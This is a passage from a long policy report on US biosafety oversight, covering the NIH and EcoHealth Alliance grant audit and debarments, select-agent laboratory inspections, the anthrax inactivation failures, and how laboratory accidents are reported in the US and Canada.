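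NIH also mishandled the grant's termination in 2020. It cited "convenience", which was not a valid reason under the regulations, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH had attached a safety condition to the grant but gave EcoHealth no clear instructions on how, or how quickly, to report a breach. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual progress report was not immediate notice, but they told the agency to define "immediate".

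In December 2022, NIH promised to carry out the recommendation within 90 days of the audit's publication. The tracking page for the audit, HHS Office of Inspector General's *National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards*, still listed the recommendation as open in July 2026.

The auditors gave EcoHealth some credit for meeting staff from the Wuhan institute at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, visiting Wuhan every year, and assessing the risks of its subrecipients since 2017. This was more contact than many funders have with a foreign partner. But EcoHealth did not collect copies of the records during those years, when the institute was still cooperating.

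### The debarments

HHS suspended the Wuhan institute from federal funding in July 2023 and proposed to debar it, which would formally exclude it from federal grants and contracts. The institute did not respond within the 30 days allowed, and on 19 September HHS debarred it for ten years.

HHS then suspended EcoHealth and Daszak in May 2024. In January 2025 it debarred each for five years, counted from the suspensions, so EcoHealth's debarment runs through 14 May 2029 and Daszak's through 20 May 2029. The department's reasons included the late report, the missing notice about viral growth, the claim that the two experiments were the same, the claimed lockout and the failure to make a serious effort to get the notebooks.

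HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* on Daszak's own case records his defence. He denied that EcoHealth had failed to monitor the Wuhan research, ignored biosafety violations or deliberately withheld data. He accepted that it had fallen short on the 2014 grant, but asked HHS to weigh one troubled award against a decade of managing others successfully. He also pointed out that NIH had accepted EcoHealth's corrective plan in 2022, closed the audit's six open recommendations in October 2023 and lifted the special conditions on the renegotiated grant a month later. EcoHealth had also begun to require foreign partners to provide access to copies of their notebooks at least every three months.

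HHS gave the last of these arguments too little attention. The improvements may have come late, but many predated the suspension, and NIH had judged at least some of them good enough to justify relaxing its controls. Yet HHS wrote that both parties appeared to recognise the seriousness of its concerns only after it suspended them. HHS had a stronger argument about candour, because both parties still maintained the lockout story after NIH had examined the logs.

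In its separate defence, EcoHealth cited its dismissal of Daszak on 6 January 2025, offered to appoint an independent monitor and promised not to conduct or fund research on recombinant viruses. HHS replied that the changes had come too late to be credible. HHS counted the dismissal slightly in EcoHealth's favour but treated it as an aggravating factor in Daszak's case, reasoning that the dismissal showed his employer held him largely responsible.

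These findings don't settle how covid began, which is a matter for other inquiries, including an international one. The debarments concern reporting, record-keeping and honesty towards a funder, and HHS did not have to decide where the virus came from to impose them. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe either of the disputed experiments was associated with the covid virus or the pandemic. The missing notebooks neither prove a link nor clear the institute, because NIH asked only for the records behind two particular results, and nobody outside the institute has been able to read them.

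### Foreign money since the case

Since 2024, NIH has required subaward agreements with foreign partners to give the main recipient access to copies of the partner's notebooks, data and supporting documents at least once a year. If EcoHealth had collected such copies in 2018, it could have answered NIH's request from its own files. The rule still depends on the recipient, which may not want to find problems with its partner, and on NIH asking to see the copies.

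In May 2025 NIH went further and announced that it would stop issuing awards with foreign subawards until it had built a new structure, in which each foreign partner would hold its own award linked to the main one. That would give NIH the direct relationship it lacked with the Wuhan institute. The missing audit reports from NIH's existing foreign recipients suggest that this won't help much unless NIH also reads what the partners send.

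The July 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding life-sciences research in a "country of concern", or research done anywhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The ban covers even harmless research, and the U.S. Government's definition of life-sciences research includes building or renovating high-containment laboratories. For research elsewhere that could threaten health or security, an agency must first assess the risk and decide whether the institution can provide adequate oversight.

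The quality of such an assessment depends on the information the agency has. EcoHealth's grant application described the Wuhan institute as China's premier virology institute, with an accredited BSL-3 laboratory and its own biosafety committee. An agency that relied on this description would probably have approved the institute.

The director of national intelligence and the secretaries of state, agriculture and health had until 17 November 2026 to draw up a list of the entities of concern. No published list could be found in early December, but one may exist, because the policy requires publication only "as appropriate". If the list is unpublished, universities would have to guess which collaborations could lose them a grant. *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List* (Smith, 2026) describes a separate Pentagon list of institutions in China, Russia and Iran.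 The Pentagon warns researchers to be cautious about collaborating with those institutions, but its list does not define who falls under the July 2026 ban.

The ban should prevent a repeat of the Wuhan subaward, as long as the government treats China as a country of concern. It will not stop the research if someone else pays for it, and American funders will lose the progress reports, visits and contractual rights that come with a grant. Those rights failed when NIH most needed them, but for several years before that they had given the agency some information about the work.

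### A checklist for tracing one award

A gap in the records is worth asking about, but it sometimes has an innocent explanation. The original letters, where available, are the best source for a timeline because later accounts can be inconsistent. HHS's memorandum on EcoHealth, for example, dates NIH's first request for the notebooks to 5 November 2021 in one passage and to 18 November in another.

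| Step | Where to look | What a gap looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Find the award | RePORTER or USAspending | A paper credits a grant whose public description has nothing to do with the experiment |
| Read the conditions | Award notices for every year, by records request | A safety condition appears one year and disappears the next |
| Check what was done | Progress reports and their submission dates, by records request | A year is missing, or the report arrived long after it was due |
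| Identify the partners | Award notices, compared with public subaward reports | The notice names a partner, but no subaward report does |
| Follow the amounts | The recipient's single audit | The accounts show the grant but not the money passed on |
| Test access to records | The subaward agreement, from the recipient or by records request | The recipient has no right to see the partner's notebooks, or has never collected copies |
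| Reach the bench | The partner's papers and any biosafety committee minutes | A published experiment appears in no progress report or committee decision |
| Look for other laboratories and funders | Acknowledgements in papers; foundations' tax filings | A paper thanks a laboratory or funder that none of the grant records mention |
| Check eligibility | The government's public list of excluded parties, in its System for Award Management | A debarred organisation is still a partner on a current grant |

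## Inspecting laboratories

NIH supervised its Wuhan grant mainly by reading reports, and could not check them once its partner stopped responding. The Federal Select Agent Program can inspect laboratories that hold select agents, including without notice. But inspectors did not discover either of the two major anthrax failures of 2014 and 2015. They found serious problems at an Army laboratory in 2019, but the government told the public very little about them.

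### From registration to the written findings

A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent must name a responsible official, who answers for its compliance. It must also write security and biosafety plans suited to its agents, train everyone who will have access, and keep records. The programme must approve later changes, such as new rooms or agents, and approval can be slow. One laboratory told GAO in 2017 that it had lost a grant because the programme took more than a year to approve a change.

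The FBI clears staff by searching electronic records. The law bars fixed categories of people, including those under indictment for a serious crime. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, counting renewals and people cleared at more than one site. It refused 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. For the most dangerous agents, known as tier 1, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable, and keep doing so after they start work.

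Inspectors visit a laboratory before registration and before each renewal, and it can expect at least one more visit in between. The programme aims to visit BSL-4 laboratories every year. In early 2017 it decided to make all visits between renewals unannounced. By 2020 it was also using two risk scores to decide where to go, one based mainly on a laboratory's size and agents and the other on its past violations.

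One or two inspectors can inspect a simple laboratory in a day, while a large complex may need up to ten inspectors for a couple of weeks. They work through checklists drawn from the regulations, the federal biosafety manual and the NIH Guidelines. They read plans, inventories and training records, walk through the rooms and interview staff.

Critics think inspectors spend too much of this time counting. Experts and laboratory staff complained to GAO that inspectors spent hours checking vials against inventories. Some laboratories had to show that "Rob" in one record was the same person as "Robert" in another. The experts doubted that counting did much to prevent theft, because someone could take part of a sample without changing the number of vials.

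APHIS officials defended the emphasis on security, saying that security was the programme's original purpose and that an inspector can check a lock much more easily than judge whether people work safely. Both points are fair, but registered laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, and the serious incidents of 2014 and 2015 were failures of safety.

After the visit, inspectors decide which rules the laboratory broke and how badly. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sorts examples of violations into low, moderate and serious, and links them to the programme's enforcement options. The laboratory should receive the final report within 30 business days. If inspectors find a violation that needs urgent action, the programme sends a separate notice within ten business days.

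In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 per cent of them on time, and two urgent notices. A lapse in government funding that autumn delayed 19 of the 20 late reports. In 2016 CDC missed the 30-day target for about 27 per cent of its reports, and the slowest took 224 business days. The improvement matters because a laboratory may not fix a problem until it receives the findings, though a report can be prompt even if the inspection was superficial.

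A laboratory with serious or repeated violations that pose no immediate danger can volunteer for a corrective action plan, which sets a deadline for fixing each violation and puts the laboratory under close monitoring. If it declines, the programme can suspend all or part of its registration, or revoke it. The programme can also refer the case to investigators and alert the FBI to possible crimes.

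### What the annual figures leave out

The Federal Select Agent Program's latest readily available annual report, published in September 2025, covers 2024. That year one laboratory started a corrective action plan, and the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one laboratory to the agriculture department's investigators and none to the health department's inspector general, and it notified the FBI of 14 matters.

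These figures could mean that the laboratories are well run or that the regulator is lenient. They are totals, which APHIS calls "aggregate program data," so outsiders can't tell which laboratory needed the corrective action plan or compare its record with that of similar laboratories.

The programme shares some lessons with the laboratories it regulates. After GAO's 2017 audit, CDC and APHIS agreed to share information with them about common violations, the causes of those violations and common equipment failures, which should help biosafety officers avoid mistakes made at other laboratories.

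### Two agencies that inspect each other

Many of the experts GAO consulted in 2017 thought the programme could not be fully independent while CDC and APHIS ran it and also owned laboratories it inspected. Programme officials saw advantages in the arrangement, because inspectors could ask the agencies' scientists about unfamiliar techniques and the CDC inspectors belonged to an emergency-response office that could act quickly when something went wrong. Both agencies had moved their inspectors largely outside the chain of command that ran the laboratories.

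The main safeguard was for CDC and APHIS to exchange inspection duties. Under an agreement signed in 2012, APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. From March 2015, CDC would lead inspections of every laboratory that the agriculture department owned. APHIS still led inspections of the department's laboratories later that year, and its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

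GAO now considers all 11 of its recommendations carried out. CDC and APHIS confirm before each inspection that the right agency is leading it, and check again afterwards. APHIS has put in writing that the head of its inspectors reports directly to the agency's leadership. An external review in 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence, and an independent board is supposed to keep reassessing the risks.

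The inspectors still work for CDC and APHIS, and each agency now depends on the other for a fair inspection, which could tempt both to be lenient. The exchange also seems to have narrowed. The 2015 agreement covered all the agriculture department's laboratories, but the procedure adopted in December 2017 covers only those that APHIS owns. One of the inspections that GAO criticised was at a laboratory of the Agricultural Research Service, another part of the department, and APHIS could apparently lead that inspection today without breaking the rule.

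NIH's laboratories were never part of the exchange. CDC officials told GAO that they saw no conflict in inspecting the health department's other laboratories, although CDC and NIH answer to the same secretary.

Federal laboratories are also less likely to be penalized after a bad inspection. As of 2017, neither department's investigators had ever fined one. The health department's inspector general had decided not to fine them, partly because a fine would just move money within the government. That leaves suspension as the main threat, and a federal agency may be reluctant to close a laboratory that the government relies on.

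### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

In June 2014, scientists in a high-containment laboratory at CDC in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, then sent the material to colleagues in laboratories with fewer precautions. They had waited only 24 hours to see whether any surviving bacteria grew. About a week later, a staff member noticed growth on test plates that were still in the incubator. CDC first estimated that about 75 staff might have been exposed and later raised the figure to more than 80. Many took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody fell ill.

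CDC admitted in a report that July that the scientists had worked without an approved written plan, and that a harmless strain would have served their purpose. It also stopped shipping high-hazard material pending a review, according to Safety and Health Magazine. The regulator, the Federal Select Agent Program, had referred various laboratories to the health department's inspector general over incomplete inactivation, but GAO found that it did not refer the department's own laboratories for two such incidents in 2014.

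The second failure was much larger. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, used radiation to kill anthrax, then supplied it to other laboratories for research and for testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these samples and alerted CDC. This led to the discovery that Dugway had been sending out live anthrax for 12 years, to nearly 200 laboratories. When the Defense Department retested the batches still in stock, about half contained live anthrax. More than 20 people, most of them at an American air base in South Korea, took antibiotics as a precaution, but again nobody fell ill.

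Dugway had tested the bacteria after irradiation, but its samples were too small to reliably detect a few survivors. Inspectors on the normal schedule would have visited the site several times in those 12 years. They were unlikely to catch the error, because the programme considers laboratories responsible for verifying that their own procedures work. Once a laboratory had declared the bacteria dead, they also no longer counted as a select agent, so they were not in the inventory that inspectors checked.

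Some of GAO's experts believed that this neglect of laboratory procedures had contributed to both failures. In January 2017, the government revised the regulations to require validation of inactivation methods. Inspectors can now ask for evidence that a method works, which is more useful than a record that somebody applied it.

An inventory can also omit materials that everyone has forgotten. In July 2014, NIH discovered decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room of an FDA laboratory on its campus. Inspectors who only check that the listed vials are present will not find unlisted ones like these.

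### Two closures at Fort Detrick

Inspection worked better at Fort Detrick, an Army base in Maryland with several high-containment laboratories. CDC inspectors visited the Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases there in June 2019. A flood in May 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the laboratories' waste water, and the inspectors found problems with the chemical system that replaced it. They also found that training had gaps and that staff had not followed procedures. In July, CDC suspended the institute's registration, which stopped its work on select agents such as Ebola.

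The public learned of the suspension in early August, when the institute confirmed it to journalists and briefly explained it. The CDC withheld the details, citing "national security reasons." Journalists later obtained some of the findings, including an account of someone who repeatedly stepped partly into a room without the required breathing protection while colleagues worked on a primate. The institute resumed some work in November and returned to full operation in March 2020.

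That account seems unlikely to help an attacker. CDC had a better reason to withhold details of an unrepaired waste system, but it could have published a summary once the institute had fixed the problems. The secrecy also made it easier for rumours to spread. Chinese officials later cited the closure when they suggested, without evidence, that covid might have come from Fort Detrick.

In April 2025, NIH halted all research at its Integrated Research Facility, a separate BSL-4 laboratory on the same base. Journalists learned of the halt from an internal email. The health department then announced that problems involving contract staff had compromised the facility's safety culture, and NIH put the director on leave. The department did not explain in its announcement what the contractors had done or whether a select-agent inspection had detected it.

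NIH may well have been right to stop work before anyone was hurt. But because NIH closed its own laboratory, the closure would not necessarily appear among the programme's suspensions. Someone who judged high-containment laboratories by the programme's enforcement figures could miss that a whole BSL-4 facility had closed.

### Staff vetting and discarded equipment

On 15 October 2026, the health department's inspector general announced a review of how NIH vets employees with access to high-risk pathogens at Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana, another NIH site with a BSL-4 laboratory. Bureaucracy Times, a little-known news site, reported the announcement in *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026). The inspector general has not yet reported any findings.

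Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana had requested an investigation in May, a week before prosecutors charged two of the laboratory's researchers with smuggling biological material. He cited two possible exposures to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus and a whistleblower's complaint alleging that researchers could still enter the laboratory after officers detained them at an airport in January. Sheehy also wanted the inspector general to examine how NIH treats employees under investigation, according to his office's *DOJ Charges Scientists from Rocky Mountain Laboratory with Smuggling Monkeypox* (2026). The inspector general has not confirmed that Sheehy's request prompted the review.

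The allegation about access is unproven, but it points to a weakness in the clearance system. The FBI's check identifies people whom the law already bars, so it can't help a laboratory's managers decide whether to let someone in while investigators are still determining what that person did. The review will be most useful if it establishes who at NIH can withdraw access, how quickly they can do it, and whether law enforcement has to tell them about an incident.

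Select-agent inspectors track pathogens, so they can miss risks from equipment that has been cleaned and sold. GAO reported in October 2026 that the health and agriculture departments had sold 1,316 pieces of laboratory equipment from 2022 through 2025. Nine were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers subject to export controls, according to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*. Federal regulations required the departments to tell the General Services Administration, which manages the disposal of federal property, that the nine items were controlled, but the departments did not.

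GAO also tested the system by trying to buy equipment under false identities, including that of a non-profit organisation. Its staff acquired four pieces that experts considered a possible biosecurity risk. Both departments had concentrated on decontaminating what they sold and had not assessed whether a buyer might use it to make a weapon.

In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*, the committee's chairman warns that lone attackers or hostile countries could have obtained the equipment. GAO's purchases proved that a buyer with a false identity could succeed, but not that a dangerous buyer had. Much of this equipment has ordinary uses, and selling it cheaply helps poorer laboratories. GAO called for the departments to assess the risks regularly and for the General Services Administration to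 give agencies a standard way to flag controlled items, but not for an end to the sales. CIDRAP reports that all three generally agreed.

### How to recognise a searching inspection

Inspectors who mostly read files will find missing signatures, outdated plans and inventory errors. These are worth correcting, but a thorough inspection also checks what people do. Inspectors watch staff put on protective clothing, handle samples and remove waste, and compare what they see with the written procedure. They need to visit when the laboratory is doing its riskier work, preferably without notice.

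Thorough inspectors also ask for proof. If a laboratory says that it kills a pathogen before sending it out, they ask how much of each batch it tests, how long it waits for growth and how often the test has failed. Inspectors who asked these questions would probably have found the weakness at both CDC and Dugway. In the storerooms, they check the vials listed in the inventory and look for material that isn't listed.

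Inspectors speak to technicians, cleaners and contractors without a manager in the room, because these people often know which rules everybody ignores. They ask about the last person whose access the laboratory withdrew, and when that person's card stopped opening the doors. After the laboratory reports that it has fixed a serious problem, they return to check.

Outsiders rarely see an inspection report, but they can ask the laboratory questions whose answers would not help a thief. They can ask how many inspectors came, how many days they stayed, and whether they gave notice. They can also ask which agency led the visit, whether it belongs to the same department as the laboratory, how many findings were serious, and whether anyone returned to check the repairs. A long list of findings may reflect a thorough inspection more than a bad laboratory, so a large complex that passed a two-day visit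 with no findings may deserve more questions than one where ten inspectors spent two weeks and found several serious problems.

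## Getting accidents reported

Inspectors spend at most a few weeks a year inside a laboratory, so overseers learn about most accidents only if the laboratory tells them. On 9 February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University was infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium then on the select agent list. CDC inspectors made a routine visit thirteen days later, but neither they nor the worker had any way of knowing about the infection. The university knew by April but did not tell CDC for another year.

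### Who must report what, and how fast

Three sets of federal rules require laboratories to report accidents. A laboratory must immediately report the theft, loss or release of a select agent, or a worker's exposure to one, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes 2007), testimony to Congress by GAO's chief technologist. The NIH Guidelines set reporting deadlines that depend partly on the biosafety level. Workplace law covers serious injuries of any kind.

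| Event | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, loss or release of a select agent, including a worker's exposure | CDC or APHIS | Immediately, then a written form within seven days |
| Overt exposure at BSL-2, in research under the NIH Guidelines | NIH and the biosafety committee | Immediately |
| Overt or potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4, in research under the Guidelines | NIH, the committee and the biosafety officer | Immediately |
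| Any other significant problem, violation, accident or illness in that research | NIH | Within 30 days |
| Work-related death | The workplace regulator | Within eight hours |
| Work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | The workplace regulator | Within 24 hours |

The workplace rules suit injuries from falls and machinery better than infections. An employer has to report a hospital admission only if it happens within 24 hours of the accident, and a death only if it happens within 30 days. Most infections take longer than a day to put anyone in hospital. The worker at Texas A&M first felt ill more than six weeks after the accident.

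Other accidents are not covered by these rules. Suppose a university technician jabs a finger with a needle carrying an ordinary strain of tuberculosis. The strain is not a select agent and nobody has modified it, so the university does not have to report the accident to CDC's programme or NIH. A company without federal money would not have to tell either of them even if the strain were modified. If the technician later develops tuberculosis, the doctor must notify the health department, but that duty concerns the patient, not the laboratory. No federal rule requires anyone to report a near miss, where something went wrong but nobody came into contact with the microbe.

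Even where a rule clearly applies, somebody has to decide whether a problem was "significant" or an "exposure" took place. The person who had the accident, or that person's supervisor, usually decides first. Two universities made decisions that their overseers later disputed.

### Texas A&M and the infection nobody reported

The infected worker held a doctorate, had directed a BSL-2 laboratory for five years and knew how to handle tuberculosis safely, but she was not authorised or trained to work with *Brucella*. On 9 February 2006 she entered the laboratory under escort to help operate an aerosol chamber, which exposes animals to airborne microbes, and she cleaned the chamber afterwards. Her protective glasses were adequate for tuberculosis but did not fit tightly, and investigators concluded that the bacteria entered through her eyes.

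When she fell ill, her doctor diagnosed flu. The symptoms persisted, and she remembered the chamber only after a specialist found an unknown microbe in her blood. The state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April. The delay had made her condition worse, and CDC thought that if she had not remembered, the infection might have reached her nervous system or the lining of her heart. *Brucella* seldom passes from person to person, but a more contagious microbe could have spread widely, because she went about her normal life for much of those weeks.

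The university did not tell CDC about the infection. In November 2006, GAO staff visited the campus and met all the key officials who knew about it. GAO asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, and according to Rhodes, the officials did not mention the infection.

A records request by the Sunshine Project, the watchdog group that had surveyed biosafety committees' minutes, revealed the infection in April 2007. The group was examining laboratories that hoped to host a new federal biodefence facility. It used the Texas public-records law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The university notified CDC the same month, by the Sunshine Project's account in CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

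CDC inspectors then found from clinical records that several other workers had elevated levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the microbe that causes Q fever. Nobody had reported those either. On 30 June CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents, and in late July it sent in a team of 18. The team's findings, listed in CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), included three missing vials, *Brucella* experiments that CDC had never approved, and at least seven cases of unapproved people having access to select agents.

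The university accepted that it should have reported the brucellosis sooner but said that the incidents had posed no threat outside the laboratory. Its officials also said they had believed they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That could explain why the university didn't report the Q fever exposures, but not why it didn't report the *Brucella* infection, which had been a confirmed illness since April 2006. The biosafety officer told GAO that he had investigated the infection and written a report, but the document GAO received was dated 17 June 2006 and discussed incidents from 2007. The university did not explain the discrepancy.

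The university had a better case on Q fever. One of the workers had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the microbe was present, and another claimed to have been exposed many years before. A raised antibody level shows that someone has been exposed to a microbe, but it doesn't reliably show when. CDC still believed that the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. For a while the university reported every raised level it found. Then it stopped, and argued to CDC that an exposure should count only once symptoms appeared. Only about half of the people infected with *C. burnetii* become ill, so this definition would have hidden roughly half of the infections and delayed reports of the rest. CDC officials objected, but agreed that the terms needed a clear definition and began drafting guidance.

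In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, the largest penalty for select-agent violations up to then. The inspector general's office could have sought up to $500,000 for each violation and counted more than a dozen, so the maximum was above $6 million. The university disputed that count. Its new president, Elsa Murano, said she had proposed a large sum so that research could restart quickly. She also acknowledged that the university was at fault, according to EHS Today's *University Agrees to Pay $1 Million for Lab Safety Breaches*. Formally, though, the university denied liability, as did every other party that settled, according to HHS OIG's penalty archive, *Select Agents and Toxins*.

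Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project doubted that Texas A&M's $1 million fine would deter other institutions. He thought "the heaviest price" had come from publicity, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). He was probably right, but an institution that reports an accident promptly gets the same bad publicity, and a university that noticed this might decide to be more guarded about what it records.

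### Wisconsin and the disconnected air hose

In December 2019 a trainee at the University of Wisconsin-Madison was working with ferrets and an H5N1 bird flu virus that scientists had modified to spread through the air between mammals. The hose that supplied her with filtered air came loose, so she may have breathed the air in the room. According to a column in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, which draws on the journalist Alison Young's book *Pandora's Gamble*, the university ended her quarantine without telling state or local health officials. It took almost two months to inform its own biosafety committee and two months to inform NIH. The trainee did not catch the virus.

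The university's reasoning is known mostly through NIH, which told Young that officials had not thought they needed to report the event because they saw "no reasonable risk of virus exposure", presumably because the hose was off only briefly. A representative also defended the university's lack of openness, telling Young that most people are not equipped to judge the risk.

The second argument has no bearing on NIH or the biosafety committee, which exist to judge such risks. The first is a serious claim about what the rule means, because NIH requires immediate notice of "potential" exposures in high-containment laboratories, and a university could reasonably say that a remote possibility is not a potential exposure. But the trainee had been in quarantine, which suggests that somebody at first thought the possibility was real. If the university was using the quarantine to work out whether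 she had been exposed, an outside opinion would have been most useful then. By the time NIH heard in February, any illness would already have appeared.

The University of Wisconsin-Madison (2017) already had a biosafety-committee policy that set out how staff should report exposures internally and the criteria and timeline for telling NIH. But the policy could not settle whether a loose hose counted as an exposure, and university employees made that decision.

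### Why people stay silent

Some accidents go unreported because nobody notices them at the time. In 2012 CDC described 11 laboratory infections over six years, and in every case people recognised the accident only after they found that a worker was infected. Staff who know about an accident also have reasons to keep quiet. Rhodes lists bad publicity, scrutiny from funders and the loss of future grants. Colleagues also tend to assume that an infected worker made a mistake. In 2003 a SARS researcher in Taiwan caught the virus while hurrying to clean up a spill before a trip, and hid at home instead of telling the authorities. His father said his son wanted to die there rather than shame his laboratory and his country. The case became known only when the father threatened to kill himself unless his son went for treatment.

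Safety measures can discourage people from reporting accidents. In 2013 a Wisconsin researcher pricked a finger with a needle containing an engineered H5N1 virus, and NIH discovered that the university had no dedicated quarantine rooms, despite earlier assurances. The university argued that confining quarters might lead researchers to hide their exposures. That is a poor reason to send home someone who may have bird flu, but the concern is reasonable, and a laboratory could address it by offering a comfortable room and full pay during quarantine.

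Few studies have measured how many laboratory accidents go unreported. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared questionnaires completed by staff at a Brazilian institute with the official accident forms. Staff had never formally reported 13 of 29 accidents (45 per cent), including all five scratches. The sample is tiny and includes falls and crushed fingers, so it can't give a rate for infections. It does show that people at a specialist research institute leave many accidents unreported, even when nothing scandalous has happened.

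Hospitals have studied the problem much more. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles and found 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. The most common barrier was fear of adverse consequences, with 161 mentions, while awkward reporting systems had 110. These counts reflect what researchers write about more than what matters most, but nurses give similar answers when asked directly. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 59 per cent favoured an explicit no-blame policy, almost as many wanted anonymous or confidential reporting, 55 per cent wanted to hear what came of their reports, and 49 per cent wanted shorter forms. Only 4 per cent thought nothing would change their behaviour. At another hospital, reports rose by a third after it introduced an anonymous electronic system.

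### What protects staff who speak up

The main American protection for staff at universities and companies with federal grants is section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code. It bars contractors, grant recipients and subrecipients from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a violation of law related to the grant and a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the information is evidence of such wrongdoing, and an employer cannot make staff sign away this protection.

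The law protects disclosures only to certain people and bodies: members of Congress and their committees, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who manage the grant, law enforcement, a court, or a manager at the institution whose job includes dealing with misconduct. A technician who tells a journalist, a neighbour or a group like the Sunshine Project is not protected. A technician who tells only a supervisor whose job doesn't include dealing with misconduct may not be protected either. The law covers employees, so a student on a stipend may not know whether it applies to them. A single loose hose might not count as a substantial and specific danger, although failing to report it could violate the grant's terms.

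The remedy is also slow. The employee complains to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate, and the agency then has 30 days to decide. The employee can sue only after a refusal or a long delay. A postdoctoral researcher's one-year contract may have ended by then, and the law cannot make a professor write a favorable reference.

A worker at a private company without federal money has less protection. Workplace law forbids retaliation for raising a safety concern, but the worker has only 30 days to report retaliation to the regulator. Federal scientists have a separate whistleblower law. Anyone can also use the confidential hotlines for select agents. These protections mainly help people who believe their employer is hiding something. They do little in the much more common case where someone is reluctant to admit their own accident, such as dropping a flask.

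### What a clean record is worth

A laboratory that has an accident every six months on average can still be more likely than not to report none in a given year. Suppose each accident has a 30 per cent chance of being reported. The laboratory will then file an average of 0.6 reports a year. If the accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, and the chance of no reports in a year is exp(-0.6), or 55 per cent.

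The table compares this laboratory, A, with two others. B has as many incidents as A but reports nearly all of them. C has a tenth as many incidents and reports the same share of them as B.

| Laboratory | Incidents per year | Share reported | Average reports per year | Chance of a clean year | Chance of five clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 55% | 5% |
| B | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 17% | Under 0.1% |
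| C | 0.2 | 90% | 0.18 | 84% | 41% |

Someone who thought a laboratory was equally likely to be A or C should still put the chance of A at about 40 per cent after one clean year. Five clean years would lower it to about 11 per cent. B is exactly as dangerous as A but files three times as many reports, so a newspaper that ranked the three laboratories by number of reports would name B as the worst.

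The figure of 30 per cent is only an illustration. At the Brazilian institute's rate of 55 per cent, laboratory A would have a clean year about one time in three. The assumption that each accident is reported or hidden independently matters more. A laboratory that hides one accident probably hides others, because the same supervisor makes the decision each time. Suppose three laboratories in ten report everything and seven report nothing. The overall reporting rate is still 30 per cent, but seven in ten laboratories will have a clean record no matter how long they are watched. In that case a long clean record is hardly more reassuring than a short one, and an overseer has to find unreported accidents by other means.

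### Canada's compulsory system

In Canada, every laboratory licensed to handle human pathogens or toxins must report incidents to the national public-health agency on standard forms. A unit called Laboratory Incident Notification Canada has collected these reports since December 2015 and publishes an analysis every year. Laboratories must also keep an internal record of all their biosafety and biosecurity incidents. Inspectors compare that record with the laboratory's reports when they visit, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, an overview of reports from 2016 to 2022.

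CDC found the Q fever cases at Texas A&M in much the same way, by reading clinical records it had not seen before, but only because its inspectors had already come to the campus over the brucellosis. A routine comparison would probably have revealed the cases earlier. It would also help in a case like Wisconsin's, where staff knew about the event and had not yet told the authorities, but it can't reveal an accident that a worker never mentioned to anyone.

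*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* acknowledges several limits in its data. Some exposures may go unreported, and the analysts cannot estimate how many. The agency does not collect the size of each laboratory's workforce, so nobody can calculate a rate of exposure per worker. So few exposures are confirmed each year that a rise or fall may be due to chance. The person who fills in the form judges how severe the incident was, sometimes from another person's account. The analysts also found no comparable national system in any other country, which made it hard to put their results in context. The 2023 edition reported the same difficulty.

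Reports from American laboratories could not support such a comparison today because they go to separate agencies that use different definitions. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, surveyed the field and passed the comments to NIH. One respondent thought legislation like Canada's was unnecessary but wanted someone to confirm whether institutions were under-reporting.

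### The August 2026 draft

NIH's draft biosafety policy would change what institutions report and who can read the reports. The draft also covers unmodified pathogens, so it would apply to the hypothetical needlestick with ordinary tuberculosis if the university had NIH funding. Institutions would have to notify NIH of certain serious incidents within 24 hours and send a complete report within 30 days, according to CITI Program (2026), which trains research staff in compliance.

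NIH wants institutions to report confirmed or potential laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, BSL-2 accidents that need treatment specific to the microbe, and breaches of the rules. Institutions would handle other incidents themselves. Biosafety professionals had asked for something like this. In March, ABSA International argued that reporting minimal-risk exposures was a burden and might add nothing at the national level.

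The draft would improve reporting from high-containment laboratories. Under the present rule, Wisconsin could argue that a loose hose was not a potential exposure. Under the draft, these laboratories would have to report "any incident" to NIH, and the draft form has a box for failures of protective equipment. The draft is less satisfactory for BSL-2 laboratories, where whether an incident must be reported depends partly on what treatment the worker needs. A worker splashed with a virus that has no specific treatment might need only first aid, and the institution would then not have to report the splash unless it counted it as a potential infection.

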